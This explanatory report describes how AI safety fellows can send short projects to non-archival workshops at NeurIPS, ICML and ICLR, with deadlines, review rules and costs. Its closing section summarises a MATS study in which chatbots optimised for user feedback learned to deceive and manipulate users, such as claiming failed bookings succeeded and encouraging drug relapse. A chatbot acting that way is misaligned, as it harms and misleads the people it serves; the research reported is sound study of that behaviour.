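# Non-archival safety workshops at machine learning conferences as outlets for short research projects

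## What non-archival workshops are and how their rules work

Much of the published research in machine learning appears at three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each has a main track, its central and most heavily reviewed set of papers, and a main-track paper has about the same standing as an article in a good journal in other fields. Each conference also sets aside a day or two for workshops, which are one-day events on a single theme. A workshop has its own organisers and often its own call for papers, a notice that sets the topics, length limits, deadlines and submission rules. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for December 2026, split between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. ICLR had room for 40 in Rio de Janeiro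 earlier in the year, and Neu and Paquette, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, counted 44 at ICML in Seoul.

Most workshops review and display papers without formally publishing them, which makes them a natural first outlet for small or unfinished projects. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, produces many such projects through fellowships. These are fixed-length programmes, usually of ten to thirteen weeks, in which newer researchers carry out a project under a more experienced supervisor. Fellows typically finish with a full or partial result and a rough draft. An outlet with a deadline pushes them to make the draft readable, and it gives them work that people outside the fellowship have looked at, which they can show to employers or doctoral programmes. The main conference track is slower. ICLR set its 2027 paper deadline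 for 25 September 2026 and its final decisions for 16 December, a wait of nearly twelve weeks, which is about as long as a fellowship.

### How a workshop differs from the main track

ICML asks main-track authors for "original and rigorous research", with claims supported by reproducible experiments or sound theory. It wants its workshops to be informal forums that lean towards new ideas and open problems. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the NeurIPS workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes workshops as a venue "for discussion of work in progress and future directions".

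Workshop papers can also be much shorter. NeurIPS and ICLR limit the main text of a main-track submission to nine pages and ICML to eight, not counting references and appendices. Workshops commonly offer two lengths. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a safety-related workshop at ICLR 2026, took short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to nine. ICLR has promoted very short papers, first by creating a separate track for them in 2023, for newcomers without the resources to write a full paper, and then by moving them to the workshops two years later, as it explains in *Tiny Papers in 2025*. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues write that such a track can include a test of a simple unpublished idea or a follow-up experiment on somebody else's paper, which describes many fellowship projects.

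Workshops differ most from the main conference in how they review papers. In the NeurIPS main track, reviewers write reports, authors respond, both sides discuss the responses, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) weighs the result. At a workshop, the organisers decide whether and how to do any of this. In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, McAllister and Gal told organisers in 2023 that reviewing was optional. They wrote that some workshops check little more than fit and correctness, and that workshops generally accept 50–90% of submissions. That range is a rule of thumb from two people who have run workshops, but at least one recent workshop falls within it. UniReps, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on how different neural networks come to represent things alike, received 205 submissions and listed 140 accepted items, about 68%. Its reviewers wrote 521 reviews,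 roughly two and a half per submission, so a workshop can accept most submissions and still review them.

A main-track paper appears in the conference's published proceedings, while a workshop paper normally gets a poster, sometimes a short talk, and often a public page on OpenReview, the website that most of these conferences and workshops use to handle submissions.

### Archival and non-archival

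An archival paper has been published in formal proceedings or a journal, and its authors normally cannot publish the same work elsewhere. A non-archival paper has been reviewed and presented but not formally published, so its authors can usually still submit it to another venue. Dual submission means having the same work under review at two venues at once. Conferences forbid it between archival venues but mostly tolerate it when one of the two is a non-archival workshop.

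The word "archival" is slightly misleading because it has little to do with whether anyone keeps a copy. A non-archival paper can stay on OpenReview for years. ICLR uses the word in both senses on one page of its author guidelines. It describes all submissions as "archival for scientific purposes", meaning that nobody can delete them, but classes rejected submissions as non-archival, meaning that the authors may send them elsewhere.

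Archival status can make it harder for an author to publish the same work again. The NeurReps *call for papers*, from a workshop on symmetry and geometry in neural representations, describes an archival proceedings track and a non-archival track for four-page extended abstracts. Authors in the proceedings track must add at least 30% new material before they publish the work in another venue, while those in the extended abstract track face no restriction. The 30% requirement is a substantial burden for someone who has three months of results and hopes to build on them.

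NeurIPS has long preferred non-archival workshops. In 2016 a post on nlpers, a blog about natural language processing, contrasted workshops at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) with those of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose papers went into a permanent anthology. The blogger thought the archival rule backfired because it risked filling workshops with papers that their authors had given up on getting into the main conference.

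### The NeurIPS rules for 2026

For 2026, Zamzmi and colleagues state that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and "do not appear in proceedings". This is a change from 2023, when McAllister and Gal told organisers that NeurIPS would not publish workshop proceedings but that a workshop could set up its own. Some did, as recently as 2025. UniReps' *Call For Papers* for that year offered a nine-page archival track alongside its non-archival abstracts, and the resulting papers fill a volume of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, *UniReps*. The 2025 chairs, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, did not include a statement that all papers are non-archival in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*. The 2026 statement appears in the answers to frequent questions, outside the list of hard constraints, but on a plain reading it rules out a track like the one advertised by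 NeurReps, which is on the 2026 programme.

The second rule is that workshops are not for work that has already appeared at conferences on machine learning or related fields. They should not include work from the NeurIPS main track, even as part of an invited talk. Zamzmi and colleagues ask organisers to say so in their calls for papers. The 2025 guidance had the same exclusion.

A third rule, which is new and could surprise fellows, bars anyone with a personal conflict of interest with a workshop's organisers from submitting to that workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues give an organiser's own doctoral students as the example and do not mention fellowships. But the NeurIPS main track counts anyone who has co-authored research with you in the last three years as a personal conflict. If workshops define the term the same way, a fellow whose supervisor helps to run a workshop would have to send the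 paper to a different one.

### One four-page paper, from upload to conference

A fellow might spend the summer of 2026 testing whether a simple classifier can use a language model's internal activity to detect when the model's answers are false. If the classifier works on one model and one dataset, the result would fill a four-page paper.

The fellow first needs an OpenReview profile. NeurIPS warns that a profile without an institutional email address can spend up to two weeks in moderation, and a fellow between universities may not have such an address. The fellow then chooses a workshop. AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on research publishing, has a four-page non-archival track with typical terms: submission on OpenReview by 29 August, a decision on 29 September, a final version by 10 October and the event in Atlanta in mid-December. If the workshop reviews double-blind, as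 many do, the fellow removes the authors' names from the PDF. The fellow can still post a preprint (a public copy, usually on arXiv, before or without formal publication), since none of the three main tracks counts a preprint as publication.

The fellow can send the same four-page paper to two workshops at once only if both allow it. AI4Science's *Workshop Summary* for ICML 2026 forbids submitting to several ICML workshops at the same time, but states that its accepted papers remain eligible for archival venues later.

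Two or three people then review the paper, if the organisers follow the usual advice. McAllister and Gal suggest accepting a paper that all three reviewers favour, probably accepting one that two favour, and reading the reviews closely when only one does. They also warn that some reviewers will judge a workshop paper as if it were a conference paper. If the idea is new and on topic, they advise organisers to consider setting aside rejections based only on weak experiments. Our fellow's single dataset should therefore not be enough to get the paper rejected. The fellow may not be able to respond to the reviews, though. Actionable Interpretability, a workshop at ICML 2025, had no rebuttal phase.

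If the paper is accepted, the fellow uploads a final version and presents a poster in December. NeurIPS lets workshop organisers decide whether to make accepted papers public, as long as they tell authors what they plan to do. ICLR requires its workshops to make every accepted paper public on OpenReview.

Over the winter the fellow tries the classifier on more models, and the four pages grow to eight or nine. All three main tracks will take the longer paper:

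- NeurIPS permits dual submission to non-archival workshops in so many words. It also tells reviewers who recognise a paper from a workshop not to mention this in their reviews, because doing so could reveal who the authors are.
- ICML's 2026 call exempts papers that "have been or are being presented" at workshops without published proceedings.
- ICLR's 2027 guidelines exempt papers from workshops, which they define as venues without publication proceedings.

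So an earlier workshop version does not count as prior publication at any of the three, provided that the workshop published no proceedings. Only the NeurIPS rules explicitly cover a paper that is still under review at the workshop, but researchers routinely submit to a conference and a workshop in parallel. Our fellow could have sent a longer version to ICLR in September, before the workshop had replied.

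Some computer vision conferences outside these three treat a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as a prior publication, which is why McAllister and Gal recommended the four-page limit. A fellow who expands a draft to nine pages for the workshop's long track may unknowingly make it ineligible for those conferences.

The main track is also harder for newcomers. NeurIPS has a category for risky ideas with preliminary results, "Concept & Feasibility", but says it expects the bar there to be high. ICLR now limits each author to one submission on which nobody has previously published at a recognised venue. It says that much of the recent surge in submissions to machine learning conferences comes from teams with no one qualified to review. The limit doesn't apply if a supervisor with one accepted paper is listed as a co-author. Every ICLR submission also becomes public under its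 authors' names, even if it is rejected. ICLR advises first-time authors who are unsure whether they have done enough work to keep going and submit next year. That is probably good advice for the fellow in December, with one dataset, and presenting a workshop poster in the meantime has no downside.

If a main track accepts the longer paper, it becomes archival and its travels through conferences and journals are over.

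### Taking a published paper back to a workshop

Moving a paper from a workshop to a conference is easy everywhere, but conferences differ on whether a published conference paper can go to a workshop. The term "non-archival" doesn't settle this, because it covers what authors may do with a paper after the workshop, not which papers organisers will accept. Latent Implicit Thinking, an ICLR workshop, is non-archival, but its *Call for papers* excludes anything already published at a machine learning venue.

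As noted above, NeurIPS excludes published machine learning work from its workshops. ICLR is less strict: Araujo and colleagues write that workshops should "not primarily" be a venue for such work, which allows some. ICML's call for workshop proposals has no rule on the matter. Its Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited papers already accepted to ICML's main track, as well as papers then under review at NeurIPS (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). (Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internals.) In 2025, ICML's Actionable Interpretability workshop went further and gave accepted ICML papers their own track, with no second peer review.

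Even at NeurIPS, practice has been looser than the guidance. ML4PhysicalSciences' *Submission instructions and review process* for 2025 allowed short versions of work already published in, for example, a physics journal, and excluded only work from the NeurIPS main track. UniReps accepted 15 "conference-to-workshop posters" that year. The label suggests that these were conference papers, which Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues had told organisers to discourage. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), then at NeurIPS, welcomed papers still under review for the main conference, which the rules allowed at the time of submission. But the guidance also said that work presented at the main conference should not appear in a workshop, which put authors accepted to both in an odd position.

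## Fitting a twelve-week project to the 2026 conference calendar

The rules let a fellow send a short paper to a workshop first and a longer one to a main track afterwards. The month a twelve-week project starts mostly determines whether the dates suit it. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each have one main-track deadline and one suggested workshop deadline a year, so a project that ends just after a deadline can wait months for the next one.

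The table is sorted by paper deadline. For workshops, it gives the conference's suggested submission date and the date by which organisers should send decisions. Individual workshops set their own deadlines, sometimes weeks later. The last two columns show the number of weeks, rounded, from the paper deadline to the decision and to the first day of the event.

| Track | Papers due | Decisions | Event | Weeks to decision | Weeks to event |
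|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 main | 24 Sept 2025 | 25 Jan 2026 | late April 2026, Rio de Janeiro | 18 | about 30 |
| ICML 2026 main | 28 Jan 2026 | 30 April | 7–9 July, Seoul | 13 | 23 |
| ICLR 2026 workshops | 30 Jan 2026 | 1 March | 26–27 April, Rio de Janeiro | 4 | 12 |
| ICML 2026 workshops | 24 April 2026 | 15 May | 10–11 July, Seoul | 3 | 11 |
| NeurIPS 2026 main | 6 May 2026 | 24 Sept | 8–10 Dec, Sydney; 9–11 Dec, Paris and Atlanta | 20 | 31 |
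| NeurIPS 2026 workshops | 29 Aug 2026 | 29 Sept | 11–12 Dec, Sydney; 12–13 Dec, Paris and Atlanta | 4 | 15 |
| ICLR 2027 main | 25 Sept 2026 | 16 Dec | late April 2027, San Francisco | 12 | about 30 |
| ICML 2027 main | 22 Jan 2027 | 3 May | 31 July–6 Aug (whole conference), Rio de Janeiro | 14 | 27 |
| ICLR 2027 workshops | 1 Feb 2027 | 26 Feb | 29–30 April, San Francisco | 4 | 12 |

Nearly all of these dates come from the conferences themselves. For the main track, NeurIPS lists 4 May for abstracts, which are required first, and 6 May for full papers. ICML lists 28 January for papers but gives no main-track notification date. The table's notification date, 30 April, comes from a third-party listing, AIScholar's *ICML 2026*, and matches the date of Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a research group's announcement that ICML had just accepted its paper. For 2027, ICLR has announced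 its workshop dates, although its call for workshops misprints the year of the event as 2026. ICML has published its main-track dates for 2027 and says it will add others as it confirms them. The location and dates of ICML 2027 come from Huang, Mairal and colleagues' *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

Most of the deadlines use "Anywhere on Earth" time, so they pass once the day has ended in every time zone. A fellow in London with a 29 August deadline has until just before 1 p.m. on 30 August.

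### Are workshop deadlines really later?

A twelve-week project started the day after a conference's main-track deadline can be finished in time for the same conference's workshops. In the 2026 round, the suggested workshop submission date fell just over 12 weeks after the main-track deadline at ICML, which would have left only two days to spare. The gap was 16 weeks at NeurIPS and 18 weeks at ICLR.

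The difference mostly disappears when one conference's main deadline is compared with another's workshop deadlines. In January, ICML's main deadline came two days before the date that ICLR suggested for its workshops. In May, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML took papers until the 8th, two days after the NeurIPS main deadline. Two other ICML workshops of interest to safety researchers had similar deadlines. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, on AI that reflects differing human values, closed on 8 May, and the AI4GOOD workshop's *Trustworthy AI for Good* gives 7 May for abstracts and 9 May for papers. The order reverses by late summer, when the NeurIPS workshop date falls four weeks before ICLR's main deadline.

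Workshop deadlines probably cluster in May because organisers set them around the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*, a list of upcoming deadlines, gives the Pluralistic Alignment deadline as 3 May, so the organisers seem to have moved it from just before the NeurIPS deadline to just after. The AI4GOOD organisers also extended their dates. Researchers who finish a NeurIPS paper on 6 May can shorten it and send it to a workshop the same week, since AI4GOOD and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop both accept papers under review elsewhere. A fellow with a small project is therefore probably competing with shortened versions of full conference papers.

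A fellow with a finished draft in early May therefore gains almost no writing time by choosing a workshop over a main track. But the paper is shorter, and the decision comes in three or four weeks at workshops that follow the conference schedule, compared with 12 to 20 weeks at main tracks.

Main-track decisions tend to arrive just before another deadline, so rejected authors can resubmit soon. ICLR scheduled its 2026 decisions five days before its own workshop date. ICML's came six days before the NeurIPS main deadline, and NeurIPS's came one day before ICLR's deadline for 2027. Workshop decisions are less well timed for resubmission. NeurIPS workshops had until 29 September to reply, four days after the ICLR deadline, so a fellow who hoped to use workshop reviews to improve an ICLR submission would have needed a workshop that replied early. The next main-track deadline was ICML's in January,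 16 weeks later.

### A summer project starting on 1 June

Suppose the fellow with the classifier started work on Monday 1 June. Twelve weeks would end on Sunday 23 August, six days before the suggested NeurIPS workshop date, which is about as good a fit as the calendar offers. To have a full twelve weeks before the suggested date, a project had to start by 6 June for NeurIPS, 30 January for ICML, or 9 November for ICLR's 2027 workshops.

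Choosing a workshop is hard because the fellow learns late which ones will run. NeurIPS published its list on 10 August, in week 11 of the project and 19 days before the suggested deadline, and warned readers not to trust informal lists. Organisers had known since about 11 July whether NeurIPS had accepted their workshops, so a fellow could find some calls for papers earlier by looking for workshops that had run before. A fellow who still needs an OpenReview profile should create it in June, since moderation could otherwise run past the deadline.

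ICLR's main deadline falls 33 days after the project ends, which leaves time for results that need another month. But an ICLR paper requires significantly more work than a course project, and a month of unfunded evenings may not be enough.

### SPAR's spring round

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a remote programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors. According to *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), its spring round ran from 16 February to 16 May, and most projects took 5 to 20 hours a week.

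ICML's suggested workshop date, 24 April, fell on the Friday of week 10. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline, 8 May, fell on the Friday of week 12, with eight days of the programme left. These dates suit the programme's schedule very well, but participants work part-time. By 8 May, a participant had put in between 60 and 240 hours, or one and a half to six weeks of full-time work. A four-page paper is realistic in 240 hours, but in 60 it would need a very small question or a mentor who had already written most of the code.

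ICML's official workshop list also came late. Neu and Paquette published it on 6 April, in week 8 of SPAR and 18 days before the suggested date. Some workshops called for submissions before the list came out. ICML told organisers on 20 March which workshops it had accepted, AI4GOOD opened for submissions on 21 March, and Pluralistic Alignment issued its call the next day.

A SPAR participant who wasn't ready in early May had a few alternatives outside the three big conferences. One was the SafeAI workshop (2026) at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in Amsterdam, which had a deadline of 28 May, 12 days after the round ended. Decisions were planned for 24 June and the workshop for 21 August. The next large batch of workshop deadlines was for NeurIPS, 15 weeks after the round ended.

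### LASR's summer round

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs runs a full-time programme in which teams of three or four write a paper under a supervisor. Its summer round ran from 20 July to 16 October. Participants spend the first week, which LASR Labs calls "week 0", assessing possible projects and stating their preferences, so research began around 27 July. The suggested NeurIPS date, 29 August, came at the end of the sixth week of the programme and the fifth week of research.

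Five weeks is too early for most results. A team with a quick first experiment could still have written four pages, or looked for a workshop with a later deadline. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that the submission date is only a suggestion, but that extending it leaves less time for review. The decision date was fixed, so even a workshop that extended its deadline could hardly have accepted papers after mid-September.

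ICLR's main deadline suited a strong project better. It fell in the ninth week of research, three weeks before the end of the programme, and a full-time team of four can do a great deal in nine weeks. For a team that missed it and finished on 16 October, the next deadlines at these conferences were ICML's main track on 22 January, 14 weeks later, and ICLR's workshops on 1 February. LASR expects its teams to submit a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper within the programme, and for a paper finished in October that mostly means a preprint.

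The three cases suggest that a programme's start date matters more than an extra week or two. Starting in February or at the beginning of June leads almost directly to a workshop deadline, while starting in late July leads to a main-track deadline or a gap of more than three months.

### Why ICML's interpretability workshop replied in June

ICML asked all of its workshops to send decisions by 15 May, its "universal notification deadline". The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop scheduled its decisions for 12 June, four weeks later. Its announcement gives no reason, but two of those weeks come from closing submissions on 8 May, two weeks after ICML's suggested date. The other two come from allowing five weeks for reviewing instead of the three in ICML's schedule. With the 8 May deadline, meeting ICML's date would have left the organisers only seven days to review everything.

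Other workshops replied after the universal deadline too. Pluralistic Alignment planned its decisions for 22 May, after a two-week review, and AI4GOOD for 1 June. ICML's call for workshop proposals set no penalty for lateness. NeurIPS says its date cannot move under any circumstances, and it may withhold free tickets from a late workshop or cancel one that stops responding. Araujo and colleagues wrote that ICLR would not extend its date either, and that workshops breaking its requirements risked cancellation. *Trustworthy AI for Good* and the other late workshops probably could not have run the same schedule at NeurIPS or ICLR. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, at ICLR, took papers until 2 February, three days after the suggested date, and still scheduled its decisions for 28 February.

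The delay was a problem for anyone short of money. ICML closed financial aid applications on 18 May, three days after the universal date, which suggests that it expected workshop authors to know their results before applying. Early registration prices ended on 24 May. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop would not notify authors until nearly three weeks later, three days before the full-refund deadline of 15 June (ICML, 2026).

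AI4GOOD's organisers sensibly told authors to apply for aid without waiting for the workshop's decision, and thought an acceptance was very unlikely to affect the outcome. A fellow could also have registered at the early price in May and cancelled in June if the workshop rejected the paper. Registering early was almost essential for anyone who needed a visa, because ICML issues invitation letters only to people who have registered, and waiting for the decision on 12 June would have left four weeks before the workshop.

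### Waiting after the programme has ended

In all three cases the decision comes after the fellowship ends. The fellow who finished on 23 August would get a decision by 29 September, five weeks later, and present in December, about 16 weeks after the project ended. A SPAR participant at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop would wait four weeks for the decision and eight for the event. A LASR team aiming for the ICLR workshops would get a decision up to 19 weeks after its programme ended and present after 28 weeks.

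The decision date matters more than the poster session date because fellows can list a paper as accepted as soon as they get the acceptance email. Until then, they can only list it as submitted or point to a preprint. A decision in September comes in time for doctoral applications due in December.

Someone also has to revise the paper after it is accepted. The Principled Design for Trustworthy AI workshop allowed six days between its decisions and the final version, while Pluralistic Alignment allowed 19. LASR pays each participant £11,000 for the 13 weeks and provides an office, but that support has ended by the time a paper accepted in February needs revising, and the team may have moved on to new jobs. Some programmes offer an extension phase of further funded months, which would cover this work. Without one, the team should agree before the last day who will answer the reviewers, make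 the poster and travel.

### What it costs to attend

The clearest cost figures come from *Travel funding to present a poster*, an appeal by Wybitul, a former participant in MATS, another fellowship programme. It sought money to attend a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, apparently in 2025, but raised nothing. Wybitul estimated $550 for a student ticket, about $750 for a return flight from Prague and about $1,200 for nine days' accommodation. The total of $2,500 is roughly two weeks of LASR's stipend. Wybitul had no university budget to draw on, as the paper's only author and a master's student working outside any laboratory.

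A one-day workshop doesn't require a nine-day stay, and three nights at the same nightly rate would bring the total to about $1,700. A fellow can also save on the ticket, since ICLR sold one-day workshop passes in 2026. It offered its student category to anyone who had been a student when they submitted an accepted workshop paper, which helps a fellow who graduates between the deadline and the event.

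Conference aid covers registration and accommodation but not travel. A full in-person award at ICML 2026 consisted of registration and seven nights in a hotel. NeurIPS (2026) offers free registration and prepaid accommodation, subject to availability, and excludes flights, trains and meals. It considers financial need, career stage and first-time attendance, which should favour fellows. With such an award, Wybitul would have paid only for the flight and meals. ICML also refunded the registration of volunteers who worked two shifts of about four hours, though they paid for their own rooms.

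The choice of workshop at NeurIPS this year also affected travel costs, because 48 of the workshops are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. The most suitable one for a fellow in London could easily have been in Australia. NeurIPS (2026) reserves one registration for each accepted workshop paper, valid only in the city where the workshop takes place and only if the organisers upload their list of papers on time. The other members of a LASR team would have to register with the general public, and those tickets could sell out. ICML (2026) sold out of general registration for the first time this summer, with 20,456 people attending in person, although workshop tickets had a separate limit.

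Fellows who can't afford the trip may be able to present remotely. AI4GOOD allowed this for posters and required in-person attendance only for talks. Remote presenters still get the acceptance and the public paper, but they lose much of the chance to meet people in the field and find collaborators, which is what Wybitul wanted the money for.

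## What LASR Labs, MATS and SPAR send to workshops

Whether fellows have a paper to submit to a workshop depends more on what the programme requires than on whether its start date leaves time to meet the deadline. LASR requires every team to write a paper. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, pairs fellows with individual mentors and lets many continue for months after the main programme ends. SPAR runs part-time for three months and ends with its own poster session.

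| | LASR Labs | MATS | SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 13 weeks, full-time, London | 12 weeks (10 until 2025), full-time, Berkeley | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week, remote |
| Supervision | One supervisor for a team of three or four | A mentor for one fellow or a small group | A mentor for each project |
| Expected by the end | A submitted paper | A talk or poster | A Demo Day presentation |
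| Afterwards | Many continue informally with their supervisors | Optional extension of six months or more | Optional continuation |

The amount of work behind each paper varies widely. After its first week, a LASR team puts 36 to 48 person-weeks into a project. A MATS fellow working alone in 2024 had ten weeks, or about 26 with the extension. A SPAR participant contributes less than seven full-time weeks. LASR's larger total helps explain why it can ask everyone for a paper, although four people don't finish a project four times as fast as one.

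### LASR's compulsory paper

LASR Labs forms its teams at the end of week 0, the opening week, when participants choose a project. In 2024, it asked participants to assess about twelve projects that week and left eleven weeks for research. It now offers a handful of projects and leaves twelve weeks. LASR Labs justifies the week by arguing that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. The week probably also saves time, because a team that picks from a list can start experiments in the second week.

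In 2023, NeurIPS workshops or ICLR accepted papers from four of LASR Labs' five groups. The program does not say how many each accepted, although an ICLR paper is a much bigger achievement. LASR Labs first reported that every 2024 team had submitted to a workshop or conference, and later that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five papers.

The 2024 round began on 1 July, nearly three weeks earlier in the year than the 2026 summer round. If the workshops closed at the end of August, as NeurIPS suggested this year, the teams had done only seven or eight weeks of research when they submitted. Having all five papers accepted is a good result, but workshops accept most submissions. At UniReps's 2025 acceptance rate of 68%, five average papers would all be accepted about 15% of the time, and teams can improve their chances by submitting to more than one workshop.

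LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. It doesn't name the track, but it probably means the main one. It gives the figure as an example of success at "top ML conferences", whereas its earlier calls for applicants specified workshops. If this were a workshop figure, it would also be odd to advertise a fall from all five papers to half. In the call for its next round, which starts in January 2027, LASR Labs also mentions three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of them an oral, a talk slot that few papers get. These could be the accepted half if the spring cohort wrote six papers, but LASR Labs doesn't say which cohorts wrote them, and a 2024 team could have spent another year on its paper.

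The same call says that LASR papers have got into "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", where "workshops" could apply only to ICML or to all three conferences. Applicants who care about the difference can ask for a list of papers and venues.

One of the 2024 papers, *A is for Absorption*, grew considerably after its first version. It is about sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally one for each human concept. NeurIPS 2024 lists an early version, presumably the workshop paper, whose subtitle limits it to spelling tasks. That version used one simple test, identifying a word's first letter, and described a failure that the team named "feature absorption". In a later version, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) dropped spelling from the title and presented the failure as a general weakness in how sparse autoencoders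 handle broad concepts that split into narrower ones, as mathematics splits into algebra and geometry. A small, clean test case is enough for a workshop paper, and a team can make the general claim in a later version.

### MATS and its extension phase

MATS has asked for less writing. In winter 2023–24, when 63 scholars (as MATS then called its fellows) took part, the two milestone assignments were a research plan and a presentation, which scholars could complete without drafting a paper. Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. This forecast may be generous, since mentors were assessing their own mentees and judging only what they could achieve. At the end of the programme, over 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Only funding was a comparable obstacle.

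Scholars finish many of the papers in the extension phase. Fifty applied for the extension after the winter programme, and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a strong research plan and independent funding, generally from a grantmaker. The extension ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024 with little formal structure, but MATS describes conference deadlines as important milestones that shaped what scholars worked on. The main NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, and ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop took papers until 29 May.

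By late May these scholars had done 17 or 18 weeks of work, including the main programme. That made a NeurIPS submission much more manageable than it would be after ten weeks, and anyone who missed the main deadline had another week to prepare a workshop paper. MATS also employed research managers, who coached scholars, met them weekly and helped with conference papers. MATS later concluded that scholars tended to get absorbed in hands-on tasks and that many would benefit from planning their projects around deadlines.

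About 75% of the extension scholars published their research in some form, including papers, forum posts and codebases. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear because MATS reports it in two ways. In one place, it says that 57% of the whole cohort published such a paper. In another, it says that conferences accepted work from 57% of the scholars who had published anything, which is about 43% of the cohort. Neither figure separates main tracks from workshops. Only 18 of the 36 scholars answered the follow-up survey, and those with a paper to report may have been more willing to reply.

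MATS had grown to about 80 scholars by winter 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the next cohort at 98 fellows with 57 mentors. That cohort finished on 22 August with ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all projects. The timing suits NeurIPS workshops, because a fellow with a finished poster in late August has most of the material for a workshop paper.

Some MATS work goes to the main track. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders improve "probes", classifiers like the one our fellow built. It found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods and appeared in the ICML 2025 proceedings. Its acceptance shows that a thorough negative result about a popular method can get into the main track, though fellows often assume that negative results belong in workshops.

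### SPAR's part-time projects

SPAR is larger and more open to beginners. Covarrubias and Topaz advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026 and required no research experience. About 58 projects were on alignment, evaluations and control, and 18 were on mechanistic interpretability, all of which suit safety workshops. About 45 more were on policy and governance, for which a policy report may be a better outlet.

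Each SPAR round ends with Demo Day, a virtual mini-conference with posters, lightning talks and prizes. The prizes totalled $7,000 in one year, and SPAR says that leading AI safety organisations attend. Demo Day therefore gives participants a deadline and a chance to meet possible employers, two of the main reasons to submit to a workshop, without anyone paying for a flight. A workshop still adds outside reviewers and an acceptance that strangers can check.

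According to SPAR, most projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants as co-authors, and ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some of the research. SPAR gives no counts and doesn't distinguish workshops from main tracks, and preprints don't need peer review. If most projects in the spring 2026 round led to a paper or preprint, there would be more than 65, enough to fill a small workshop. Some would appear long after May, because many mentors and participants keep working together after the programme ends. Participants who work five hours a week can probably produce a paper only by continuing.

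### Projects that produce nothing

The programmes reported all of these figures themselves, often in calls for applicants, and they seldom say how many projects failed. LASR's early figures are the easiest to use because they count whole teams, so readers can tell that one group in 2023 had no acceptance to report. LASR's spring 2025 figure is a percentage given without the total, and SPAR says "most" instead of giving a number.

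MATS reports that a quarter of the scholars in its 2024 extension had published nothing, not even a forum post. These scholars had already passed a selection that favoured promising projects. If the higher figure of 57% held for all 36 of them, and all came from the winter cohort, then about 20 people published a peer-reviewed paper, or a third of the 63 who started. Some of the other 27 may also have published, but the survey covered only extension scholars. The 57% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a fellow starting a ten-week project will end up with a paper.

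A programme could answer most of these questions by publishing a list of every project in a round, with each project's status a year later. Compiling the list would take perhaps a day or two.

### One project from MATS to ICLR

MATS highlights one project from its summer 2024 cohort that NeurIPS workshops accepted and that later became a conference paper. Marcus Williams and Constantin Weisser, both MATS fellows, worked with Micah Carroll, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three others to study what happens when a company trains a chatbot to win thumbs-up ratings from users.

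The team simulated the users with other language models. In the training loop, described in their forum post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and a second model rated each one on a ten-point scale from the user's point of view. The team labelled the top sixteenth "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", trained the chatbot on those labels and repeated the process. The four settings were therapy, political questions, advice about risky behaviour, and a booking service whose booking tool always failed.

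In therapy conversations, the trained chatbot encouraged users to return to drugs. In the booking service, it told users that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, it learned to manipulate them and behaved normally with the rest. The researchers then added another model to veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking service, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot began persuading people that they hadn't wanted to book.

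The work spanned the main MATS phase and the extension. Carroll (2024) presented the findings in a talk dated 25 October, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*. On 4 November the team posted a full-length preprint marked "under review", *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, had also accepted a version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback*. The workshop was on 14 December (NeurIPS, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, 2024). The team revised the preprint on 20 November and 22 February 2025, and ICLR published the paper that year.

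So the full paper had been public for almost six weeks when the workshop took place. Comments at the poster session could have influenced the final version, but they came too late for the original conference submission. The team pursued both outlets at once, as the rules on dual submission allowed. The project therefore doesn't fit very well with the usual pattern, in which a team presents a workshop paper, discusses it and then expands it.

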